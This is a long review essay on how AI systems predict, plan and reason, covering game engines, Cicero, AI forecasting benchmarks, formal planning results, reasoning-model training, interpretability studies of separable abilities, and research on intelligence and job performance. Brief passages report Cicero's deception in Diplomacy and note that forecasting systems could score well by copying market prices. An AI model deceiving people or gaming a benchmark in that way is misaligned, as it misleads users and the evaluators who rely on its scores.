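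MuZero learned its world model through training, but its search was still hand-written. In 2021 Jessica Hamrick and colleagues found that MuZero benefited from search mainly during training, and that a shallow search usually worked as well as a deep one, except in the hardest reasoning tasks.

The chess network that learned from Stockfish's evaluations went further and used no search during play. Its training data contained 15 billion evaluations from 10 million games, according to *Stop Regressing* (2024). The largest version that Google DeepMind trained in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) has 270 million parameters. It estimates the chance of winning after each legal move, and the program plays the move with the highest estimate. The program reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, a figure that *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training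 Data* (2026) also gives.

This still counts as planning because the program compares the predicted outcomes of its moves, though it doesn't try out sequences of moves. Search also helped produce its training data, as Stockfish spent about 50 milliseconds on each evaluation, or some 24 years of computing in total. The network did not fully match Stockfish, and the researchers could not say whether a larger one would. Networks from the Leela Chess Zero project, which learned through self-play with search, are stronger than this one even when they play without search. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies one of these networks.

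### Cicero's two halves

Cicero, which Meta published in 2022, combined a planner with a language model to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then all move at once. A strategy module predicted each player's moves from the board and the conversation, and chose moves for Cicero and for the player it was talking to. The language model, which had 2.7 billion parameters, wrote messages that fitted those moves, and filters removed messages that were nonsensical or revealed too much. In 40 anonymous online games, Cicero scored more than twice the average of its human opponents and finished in the top 10% of those who had played more than once.

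After further games between Cicero and people, Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues concluded in 2024 that Cicero won mostly by strategy and was worse than people at persuasion and deception. One might expect this when a system's parts learn separately, since a strong planner doesn't make the language model more persuasive.

### Forecasting real events

Forecasting elections, interest rates or wars is a harder test of prediction than playing games, which have fixed rules and quick results. AI systems improved at this forecasting very fast between 2025 and 2026. They usually consist of a general language model in a harness built for research, which Alexander (2026) calls a scaffold in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

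The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, filters the results, and asks several models for forecasts. Another model then examines their reasoning before the system gives a final probability. It was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets and similar websites.

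Parity here means only that the data did not show a clear difference between the two. The human forecasts dated from 2024, and the institute adjusts for this statistically but acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, adds in *Not So Fast* that those forecasters worked largely alone, though research shows that teams do better. It also points out that one earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown, so a system could get a good score by copying the market.

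*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench, compared forecasters with the market price they had been given. Of 527 forecasters, 442 did worse than the price, and none did clearly better after a correction for the number of tests. This is good reason to doubt that results on the market questions reflect independent judgement. The same doubt applies to people, since the superforecasters' median did not clearly beat the price either.

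Contests with new human forecasts are better evidence. The forecasting website Metaculus compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bots' average score relative to the professionals was −20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 that summer. The summer gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). In February, Metaculus (2026) had projected that AI would overtake its professionals by mid-2027. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in the summer round, so the best people may keep a small lead that the team comparison doesn't show.

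In September 2026, an AI also won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament open to people and bots, for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with one of the competing companies, compares such results to exhibition matches. The comparison seems fair for a single tournament.

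Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised forecasting systems. If so, the scaffold added to the model in those systems improves forecasting about as much as six months of progress in training. This is an informed impression, and nobody has measured it by running the same model with and without each part of the scaffold.

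The same article reports that, about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how one party's election win would change the likelihood of a stock market crash. This weakness matters more for planning, which depends on a conditional prediction for each possible action. Experts consulted for the article said AI was still worse than the best superforecasters at conditional questions, so parity on ordinary questions may overstate how useful AI predictions are for making decisions.

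### Formal planning problems

Researchers test planning in isolation by giving a system a complete description of a small world, usually written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). One file lists the kinds of object and the possible actions, along with what must be true before each action and what changes after it. For example, a truck can drive from Paris to London only if it is in Paris and a road connects the two, and afterwards it is in London. A second file gives the starting state and the goal. A program can check any proposed plan exactly by carrying out its actions in order.

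In Blocksworld, the best-known domain, a hand rearranges stacks of lettered blocks. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) lists its four actions as picking up, putting down, stacking and unstacking. The hand holds one block at a time and can't take a block that has another on top. Suppose C is on A, B is on the table, and the goal is A on B on C. Moving C to the table and then A onto B would get one pair right, but the hand would have to take A off again to put B on C. The shortest plan moves C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B.

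Language models used to be very bad at planning. Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues found that GPT-4 solved about a third of Blocksworld problems with at most five blocks, and almost none when they replaced the words in the problems with misleading or meaningless ones. A classical planner, a program that searches systematically through possible actions, solves such problems at once whatever words are used. In July 2025, *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* compared nine language models with the planner Fast Downward and still found none of them reliable.

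That conclusion is now out of date. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp wrote 360 new problems in eight domains, some with hundreds of blocks and plans of over 1,000 steps. The language models could not use tools. GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 Google model included in the current version of the study, solved 245. Scorpion Maidu, the best of the three classical planners, solved 234 with a 30-minute limit per problem.

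| Domain (45 problems each) | Task | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Rearrange stacks of blocks | 29 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack | Make and serve sandwiches | 23 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile | Paint a floor without getting stuck | 21 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic | Take passengers to their floors by lift | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers | Collect samples and send back data | 31 | 16 | 15 |
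| Sokoban | Push boxes into place | 22 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner | Collect tools on a one-way path | 30 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport | Deliver packages by truck | 33 | 30 | 34 |
| **Total** | | **234** | **245** | **231** |

In the last column, Corrêa and colleagues replaced every name with a random string, so that the model had to work from the structure of the problem. GPT-5's total fell from 205 to 152, a much larger drop than Gemini's. Gemini's written reasoning often identified the hidden domain in four cases, including Blocksworld and Sokoban, so it may have remembered useful strategies. But it solved seven fewer problems across those four domains, the same drop as across the four it didn't recognise, so memory of the domains explains little of its success.

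The overall lead of 11 problems is small, and someone who always picked the best of the three classical planners for each domain would have solved 253. The increase from 20 to 205 problems solved between two models from the same company is more important. Nobody had added a planner to GPT-5, and the researchers think the increase is probably due to its training in reasoning.

Classical planners are still much better than language models in some ways. They typically solve a problem within seconds on one processor core, while the language model DeepSeek-R1 needs over 1,000 gigabytes of specialised memory. They can also guarantee the shortest plan when asked to, which language models can't. The language models probably fail on Miconic because it is hard to write out a long plan without a mistake. Finding a plan is easy, since a lift can take passengers one at a time.

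Models also struggle when the world is not fully described. *PlanBench-XL* (2026) tests agents that must find and use software tools from a very large collection. The agents often made partial progress, then strayed from any workable plan and failed to return to one, even when they had already found the tool they needed. When the benchmark replaced a needed tool with a corrupted one, an agent had to notice the fault and make a new plan, which is a different skill from planning when everything works as described.

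### How training produces step-by-step reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method for training one, DeepSeek-R1. The model makes several attempts at a problem whose answer a program can check. A correct attempt gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. Each attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right attempt scores 1.73 and each wrong one scores −0.58. Training then makes every token in the right attempts more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely.

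Nobody tells the model which steps to take. When DeepSeek trained a version only in this way, its success rate on AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest, rose from about 16% to over 70%. It also began to write longer solutions, check its work and go back after mistakes.

One objection is that the training may only make the model use abilities it already had. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 92%. Yang Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that, with enough attempts, models without this training caught up with models that had it. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) found the same for one set of mathematics problems, but on moderately difficult puzzles reasoning models kept an advantage even when both kinds of model used the same amount of computing. A person who needs one answer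 also can't use 50 attempts without a way to recognise the right one. Training that makes an occasional success reliable therefore adds something useful, even if the model could already do every step.

### Olympiad mathematics with and without a checker

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives the best school students six problems that require proofs. DeepMind's first system for these problems, AlphaGeometry (2024), had two parts. A symbolic engine derived every consequence it could from a diagram by fixed rules, so each step was valid. When the engine got stuck, a language model suggested a new point or line, which the rules could not produce, and the engine tried again. The engine alone solved 14 of 30 past problems, and the two together solved 25.

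AlphaProof extended this to other subjects with Lean, a language in which a computer can check every line of a proof. It learned by reinforcement learning, with Lean checking which proofs succeeded, and used a search related to AlphaZero's. At the 2024 olympiad, AlphaProof and a newer AlphaGeometry together solved four problems for 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days.

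A year later, an experimental OpenAI model and a version of Google's Gemini each scored 35 points, enough for gold. They read the problems in ordinary English and wrote ordinary proofs within the contest's four and a half hours. The olympiad's graders marked Gemini's proofs, and three former medallists marked OpenAI's. Neither model solved the sixth problem.

Training had replaced the translation into Lean and the separate symbolic engine, at least for this contest. The problems differed between the years, so the seven-point gain is a rough measure. Training did not replace the checker's second use, which is to let people trust a finished Lean proof without reading it, provided that the formal statement matches the intended problem, whereas an expert has to check a proof in English for errors.

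### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

A month before that olympiad, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple argued that reasoning models had a fundamental weakness. They tested models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on four puzzles whose size they could increase. One was the Tower of Hanoi, where a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31, 8 need 255 and 10 need 1,023.

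Models with and without reasoning training did about equally well on small puzzles. Reasoning models did better on medium ones, but the accuracy of both fell to near zero on large ones. As the puzzles approached the size where the models failed, the reasoning models wrote less, though they were well below their length limit. When the prompt included the solution method, so that the model only had to carry it out, it still failed at about the same puzzle size.

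*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus, made two main criticisms. One concerned River Crossing, a puzzle in which actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another's agent unless their own agent is there. When the boat holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, yet Shojaee and colleagues had counted these cases as failures. This was clearly a mistake, and they later removed the unsolvable cases.

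The other criticism was that models stopped early to avoid very long answers. One model wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop there. When Lawsen asked for a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, models nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran few trials. But by his own corrected count, a complete 12-disk solution would fit within the output limit. Shojaee and colleagues replied that in the 8-disk puzzle the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255. Stopping early to save space would not explain an illegal move. The correct programs don't refute Shojaee's team either, because models could have learned the standard solution from the many textbooks and websites that contain it.

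Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To avoid long answers, they asked for only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies taking turns did worse. They struggled from four disks on and often moved back and forth without making progress. In River Crossing, the model solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a boat for four. The hardest cases were four or five pairs with a boat for three, where few safe sequences exist. Apple was therefore right about the Tower of Hanoi, but wrong to measure River Crossing's difficulty by the number of pairs.

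Small errors explain much of what happens in long tasks. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, it completes 255 moves without error 77% of the time, but 1,023 moves only 36% of the time. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reduced the errors from outside. It gave each move of a 20-disk puzzle to a separate call to a language model, along with the method, and repeated the call until one answer was ahead of the others by a fixed number of votes. If each vote is right with probability *p*, errors are independent and there is only one wrong answer, the chance of choosing correctly with a lead of *k* is

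1 ÷ [1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)ᵏ].

For *p* = 0.99 and *k* = 4, the chance of a wrong choice is about 1 in 100 million, so the chance of making a million moves without an error is about 99%. The system completed all 1,048,575 moves correctly, but it relied on people who knew how to divide the puzzle. The result is stronger evidence that the system can carry out a plan reliably than that it can find one.

Corrêa and colleagues collected plans of several hundred steps from newer models. These plans are also evidence against a fixed limit on reasoning at the problem size where the models Apple tested failed, though they don't show that there is no limit. The dispute showed that finding a method and carrying it out exactly for a thousand steps are different abilities, and that models acquired the first well before they were reliable at the second.

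### Memory in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, a 2026 test from the ARC Prize Foundation, makes it possible to see what a change in memory does when the network stays the same. It consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people, not only on the share of games solved.

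ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, reports the model's results with two harnesses. The standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other, the Provider Adapter, uses features that OpenAI designed. It keeps the model's private reasoning from one turn to the next and condenses the history when it gets too long.

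| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. With reasoning off, there should be little private reasoning to keep, so most of the gain without reasoning probably comes from how the adapter handles the history of what had happened, which helped more on this test than longer reasoning about each move.

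OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness at that time discarded the model's private reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support the general point.

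OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning retained, so a harness that deletes it removes something the network has learned to rely on. The memory the adapter adds is therefore not simply an independent part. The same problem would arise if an engineer trained LeCun's modules together and then replaced one. Both scores are legitimate. ARC Prize treats the standard harness as the fair comparison between companies and the adapter as a measure of what a developer's whole system can do.

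Sol scored 38.3% with the memory features, and Astra scored over 96%. The scores come from different sets of games, but the difference is so large that most of it is probably due to the newer network rather than the memory features. ARC Prize also says that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real work, and does not claim that Astra has general intelligence.

### What parts still add

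Training has replaced some parts that systems once needed, much as *The Bitter Lesson* predicted. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, and the 2025 olympiad models solved problems without a geometry engine. The best language model that Corrêa and colleagues tested plans about as well as programs that specialists designed for planning. In each case, the part had supplied knowledge of how to solve the problem, which a network could learn from enough examples or practice.

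The parts that have kept their value are search, which gives a network more computation for a hard decision, a harness, which stores what the network would otherwise lose, and a checker, which catches errors. A better network still benefits from all three. More search raised KataGo's rating by a similar amount for weaker and stronger networks.

Parts also make much of their contribution during training. The chess network that plays without search learned from Stockfish's search, and reasoning models learn from programs that check answers. Engineers can remove the part afterwards and keep a single network, but they could not have trained that network in the same way without it.

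The systems that rely on training are mostly newer and used far more computing power, so this history is not a fair comparison of the two approaches. Nobody has given a design like Cicero's as much computing power as GPT-6 Astra. One trained system can acquire prediction, planning and reasoning to a high level, but training may not be the most efficient way to get them. A classical planner on one processor is still the better choice for a delivery company with a well-defined routing problem.

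In a third harness, called PRO-LONG, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code while it played. It wrote a different set of tools for each game, including programs to read the board, models of how the game worked, search algorithms and planners. For a maze with moving guards, it wrote separate programs for pathfinding, combat and the guards' patrols, and a fourth to compare its predictions with what happened. These tools resemble the components that LeCun proposed, but Astra, a network without such components, divided the work among them itself, and did so differently for each game.

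## Whether trained networks contain separable abilities

The programs that Astra wrote during the games are outside its network, so anyone can delete one and see what stops working. Looking for parts inside the network requires different methods.

One method is to train a probe, a small classifier that guesses something, such as the next rhyme, from the network's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. Damaging the network is therefore more informative. Researchers can disable some of its units (artificial neurons) or cancel a direction, a pattern of activity across many units. If one ability fails and others survive, it is at least partly separate from them. As with brain-damaged patients, the evidence is stronger if there is a double dissociation, where one kind of damage impairs the first ability but not the second, and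 another kind does the reverse.

### Language and reasoning

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, borrowed a test that neuroscientists use to find the brain's language areas. They gave language models 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, and picked out the units that responded more strongly to the sentences. In ten models, they disabled the most selective units or, as a control, the same number of random ones. Disabling the most selective 0.125% of units, about 164 out of 131,072 in one Llama model, lowered scores on language tests by 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for random units. But when they searched in the same way for units specialised for reasoning, they found them in only three of ten models.

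This doesn't show that language is separate from other abilities, because a language model has to read a question before it can answer it. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that the damaged models could not do any task put to them in words. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) adds that setting a unit's activity to zero can put a network in a state it never normally reaches. The selected units may also have been unusually active, in which case disabling them would harm performance on every task.

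Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, largely avoided these problems. They tested six models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, on 46 tasks. Each problem had two versions with different answers, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". They scored every neuron by

(activity in version 1 − activity in version 2) × effect of its activity on the answer.

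If a neuron's activity is 2.0 in the first version of a problem and 0.5 in the second, and each unit of activity shifts the output 0.4 towards the first answer, its score is 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. For each task, the researchers selected the 0.1% of neurons with the highest scores. They then gave the model a different task and replaced those neurons' activity with their activity on the other version of the problem, which kept it within its normal range.

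| Neurons disabled | Loss of accuracy on other tasks of the same kind | Loss on tasks of other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic, code) | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Models with damaged language neurons made grammatical mistakes but mostly reasoned as before, while those with damaged physical-reasoning neurons drew wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences. This is a double dissociation between two abilities that nobody had designed the models to separate.

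The separation is only partial. Two tasks of the same kind had an average overlap of 12.9% (the neurons they shared divided by all the neurons that either used), which for two sets of 1,000 neurons means sharing about 229. Tasks of different kinds had an overlap of 3.0%, or about 58 shared neurons, while two random sets would share only about one. Han and colleagues scored neurons at the last token before the answer, so some of the arithmetic neurons may help to write a number rather than to calculate it. The researchers did check that similar wording in the questions could not explain the result.

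### Memorisation and reasoning

A model can get an answer right by remembering it or by working it out. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tried to separate the two in OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model whose training text is public. They found passages where the model, given 64 tokens, could recite the next 48 exactly.

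Their method uses the curvature of the loss, or how sharply the model's prediction error rises when someone changes its parameters in a particular direction. Suppose a small change in one direction raises the loss by 1 on each of 1,000 texts, and an equal change in another direction raises it by 50 on only one of them. The second direction matters much more for that text, but it raises the average loss by only 0.05, compared with 1 for the first. Directions with low average curvature should therefore include those the model needs only for particular memorised texts.

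The researchers removed low-curvature directions from three of the model's 32 layers, keeping 60% of the total curvature there. The share of passages it recited exactly fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. Other abilities survived to very different degrees:

| Kind of task | Score after the edit, as a share of the original |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
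| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The edit unexpectedly harmed arithmetic more than factual memory. In one problem about sheep, the edited model set out the same steps as the original model but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that a model of this size may memorise sums, or that exact calculation may need precise directions that few other tasks use. Their experiment can't show which explanation is right. The edit also affected some facts more than others. The model's accuracy fell by 78% for naming companies' chief executives but stayed about the same for naming countries' largest cities.

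A rival method that learned from examples of what to forget cut the model's recitation of passages of that kind to 6.0%, but the model still recited 60.0% of a separate set of historical quotations. After the curvature edit, it recited 16.1% of those quotations. A simpler edit that didn't measure curvature did almost as well, at 17.5%, though it did noticeably worse in a model with 1 billion parameters. Removing memorised text from the larger model may therefore depend less on curvature than the theory suggests.

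The logic scores may miss some damage, because they count only final answers. In an example that Merullo and colleagues present as improved reasoning, the edited model correctly concluded that "False or not (True) and False" is false. But it made two mistakes in getting there. It applied "or" before "and", and it judged "False or not (True)" to be true.

### Plans inside networks

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes chooses a rhyme before it starts writing the line, even though it writes one token at a time. After a line ending in "grab it", activity representing "rabbit" appeared at the line break. When the researchers suppressed this activity, the model ended the next line with "habit" instead. Adding activity for a different word at the line break also changed the ending, but the same intervention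 at other points had no effect.

Later studies suggest that planning of this kind is limited. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui used probes to look for the coming rhyme in Qwen, Gemma and Llama models of more than ten sizes. The probes could detect it at the line break in all three families, and more clearly in larger models. But when Ma and Rui altered the models' internal activity, they found that only Gemma-3-27B depended on this signal. *What's the Plan?* found that adding a suitable signal could change the rhyme in many models. These results are compatible, because a model may respond to a strong artificial signal even if it doesn't normally use the weaker one that a probe detects.

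*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* sets a stricter standard for planning, in which the representation of a future word must also cause the model to write words that prepare for it. Some models met this standard in simple sentences, where a representation of "accountant" made them write "an" instead of "a". In couplets, even large models often picked the rhyme early but seldom prepared for it far in advance.

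The evidence for planning is better in a much smaller network. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines a network that learned to play Sokoban by trial and error. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8-by-8 grid, and a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. Unlike MuZero, the network has no separate world model or search program. Its three layers process the board three times before each move.

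The researchers trained probes to predict whether a box would later be pushed off each square, and in which direction. Each probe had only 160 adjustable numbers, too few to compute much on its own. Probes given the network's activity did far better than identical probes given only the board. The researchers drew the predictions on the board as arrows, and the arrows formed routes from boxes to targets. The network extended the routes from both ends, and dropped a short route when it turned out to be blocked.

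Bush and colleagues then altered the activity to represent a different route, and the network followed that route. The network also began to benefit from extra computing time at about the same point in training as the plans appeared. Together these results are strong evidence that the network plans. They are weak evidence that it has a separate planning part, because the probes could read the plans in all three layers, and the same activity represented both where a box would go and what the network would do.

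### A shared workspace

Some neuroscientists think the brain has many specialised processors that work mostly on their own, and a "global workspace" that makes a small amount of information available to all of them. In July 2026 Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that something similar had developed in Claude models.

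They looked for internal activity that a model could readily put into words. For each layer ℓ, they calculated

J = average of (change in final activity ÷ change in activity at layer ℓ)

over 1,000 texts, counting effects on the current token and all later ones. Applying the model's usual final step to the result shows which words the activity makes more likely. If a small change raises the score of "done" by 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2 in three texts, its average effect is 0.2. Averaging matters because it picks out what the model is generally disposed to say, rather than what it happens to say in one text. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, this method revealed the words "halfway" and "done", although neither was in the instructions or the answer.

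With this activity suppressed, a model could still write fluently, understand its input and make many simple inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning when it had to reason without writing out the steps. This suggests that such reasoning in many subjects uses one shared channel of limited capacity, much like the bottlenecks in process overlap theory. But this is only half of a double dissociation, and complex reasoning may have failed just because it is harder. The damage to language neurons in Han and colleagues' study roughly supplies the other half, but in different models.

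Gurnee and colleagues note that their method mostly misses concepts that take more than one token to write, and that they found no clearly separate input processors like those in the brain theory. The work has had only partly independent scrutiny so far. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, wrote the commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) at Anthropic's invitation. They say that Anthropic's report was still changing as they wrote, partly in response to their questions.

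### Shared units, chosen tests and small models

A single unit often serves several functions, so disabling units can make separate abilities look inseparable. Suppose a network has two units, and one ability depends on the sum of their activities while another depends on the difference. Disabling either unit damages both abilities, but cancelling only the sum would remove the first ability and leave the second intact. Merullo's and Gurnee's teams worked with directions, which are weighted combinations of units' activities, for this reason. Failing to find separate units is therefore weak evidence against separate abilities. This applies to most of the models that AlKhamissi and colleagues tested for reasoning, where they found no such units.

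The choice of method and tests can also create or hide a division. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) looked for units specific to Chinese and to English in 17 models. Disabling the Chinese units hurt Chinese more than English in every model, but disabling the English units reliably hurt English more in only five. Which language seemed separate, and how clearly, depended on how the researchers measured a unit's importance. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) found that damaging a core shared by all the languages disrupted every language, while damaging language-specific parameters had smaller and more selective effects. Han and colleagues' formal-reasoning tasks grouped arithmetic with logic, while Merullo's edit separated them. Both results can be right if arithmetic and logic share some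 neurons but arithmetic also needs directions that logic doesn't.

Generalising from small models is also risky. AlKhamissi's team studied models with at most 13 billion parameters, and the Sokoban network is tiny. If anything, though, separation seems to increase as models become more capable. Han and colleagues found clear divisions in all six of their larger models, but in GPT-2, which could not do the reasoning tasks, they found only one, between language and everything else. A more serious limitation is that their models answered immediately. Recent reasoning models write thousands of tokens before answering, and an ability that is separate in a single step may depend on many others over a long solution.

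### How far the three abilities separate

The evidence for separate mechanisms is strongest for reasoning, but it shows separation between kinds of reasoning. Researchers can damage physical reasoning and leave most formal reasoning intact, or the reverse. They have not found one part that does all reasoning and nothing else. The workspace comes closest, but it also holds concepts that the model is ready to mention and is not reasoning with.

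Interventions show that some networks form plans and act on them. None of these studies removed a network's ability to plan while leaving its predictions intact. An engineer would need that result to treat planning and prediction as separate parts.

Prediction is the hardest ability to isolate because everything a language model learns in its first stage of training serves to predict text. Merullo's edit raised the prediction penalty by about 0.26 bits per token while most logic scores held up. So prediction can get somewhat worse without much loss of reasoning, but a model that could not predict text at all could not write down an argument.

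## How intelligence relates to work, income and health

Psychologists have spent a century studying how intelligence test scores relate to outcomes such as work, income and health. They have mostly used a single number, such as an IQ or a score on the general factor, *g*. If that number predicts these outcomes as well as a set of narrower scores would, then for predicting them it matters little whether the abilities behind it can be separated.

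### Job performance

In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter published a correlation of 0.51 between general ability and job performance, which became the standard figure. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, lowered it to 0.31. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023) then found a correlation of 0.22 in studies from this century, which covered 153 samples and 40,740 people.

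The first drop is mainly due to range restriction. Suppose an employer tests applicants, whose scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, and hires mostly high scorers, whose scores have a standard deviation of 10. The employer only finds out how well the people it hired do the job. They are more alike in ability than the applicants were, so ability explains less of the difference between them. If *r* is the correlation among the people hired and *U* is the ratio of the two standard deviations, the correlation among all applicants is

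rU ÷ √(1 + r²(U² − 1)).

With *r* = 0.25 and *U* = 1.5, this gives 0.36.

In a less technical article the following year, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues explained that researchers had applied the correction formula, which nobody disputes, to the wrong studies. In about 80% of studies, the people tested already work for the employer and nearly always got their jobs on some basis other than the test, so the range of their scores is usually only slightly restricted. But researchers took the size of the correction from the other 20%, where employers had tested applicants, and applied it to all the studies.

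Sackett and colleagues pointed out that correcting the average for restricted scores gives too high an estimate when only some of the studies have them. Suppose the true correlation is 0.36 everywhere. The 20% of studies with restricted scores will show 0.25, and the other 80% will show 0.36, for an average of about 0.34. Correcting that average with *U* = 1.5 gives 0.47, far above the true value.

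The second drop, from 0.31 to 0.22, comes from newer data. All the studies behind Schmidt and Hunter's figure are now at least 50 years old, and most were of manufacturing jobs. Sackett and colleagues mention the hypothesis that employers now judge people more on teamwork and helpfulness, for which ability matters less than it did for the quantity and quality of a factory worker's output. This is plausible, but nobody has shown that it explains the drop.

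The correlation in the raw data is lower still, at 0.16. Supervisors' ratings of performance are unreliable, since two supervisors often disagree about the same worker. Dividing the raw correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability estimates what it would be if the ratings were perfectly reliable. With the reliability of 0.60 that Sackett and colleagues used, 0.16 becomes 0.21. The small remaining difference comes from correcting for range restriction only in the studies that tested applicants.

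### What 0.22 means for one worker

If the correlation between intelligence and job performance is 0.22, a worker who scores one standard deviation above average can be expected to perform 0.22 standard deviations above average, which is better than about 59% of her colleagues. When two colleagues are 15 IQ points apart, the one with the higher score will perform better about 56% of the time, or 66% if the correlation is 0.51. At a correlation of 0.22, ability accounts for about 5% of the differences in performance, so a manager can predict very little about someone's performance from IQ alone.

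The same correlation is more useful to an employer that hires many people. If it hires the top tenth of applicants on an ability test, they will score about 1.75 standard deviations above average and should perform 0.39 standard deviations better than people hired at random. Using the old correlation, the expected gain would have been 0.90 standard deviations.

The correlation also varies widely between workplaces. The corrected correlations in *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* have a standard deviation of 0.11, which implies that about 80% of them lie between 0.08 and 0.36.

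Other information about applicants can replace much of what an ability test provides. Sackett and colleagues considered an employer who combines six methods, including an ability test, structured interviews, a questionnaire about people's past and a test of conscientiousness. Dropping the ability test lowers the combined correlation with job performance from 0.61 to 0.56 on the new estimates, compared with a fall from 0.66 to 0.46 on the old ones. The structured interview is the best single method on the new estimates, with a correlation of 0.42, though its results vary even more between workplaces than those of the ability test.

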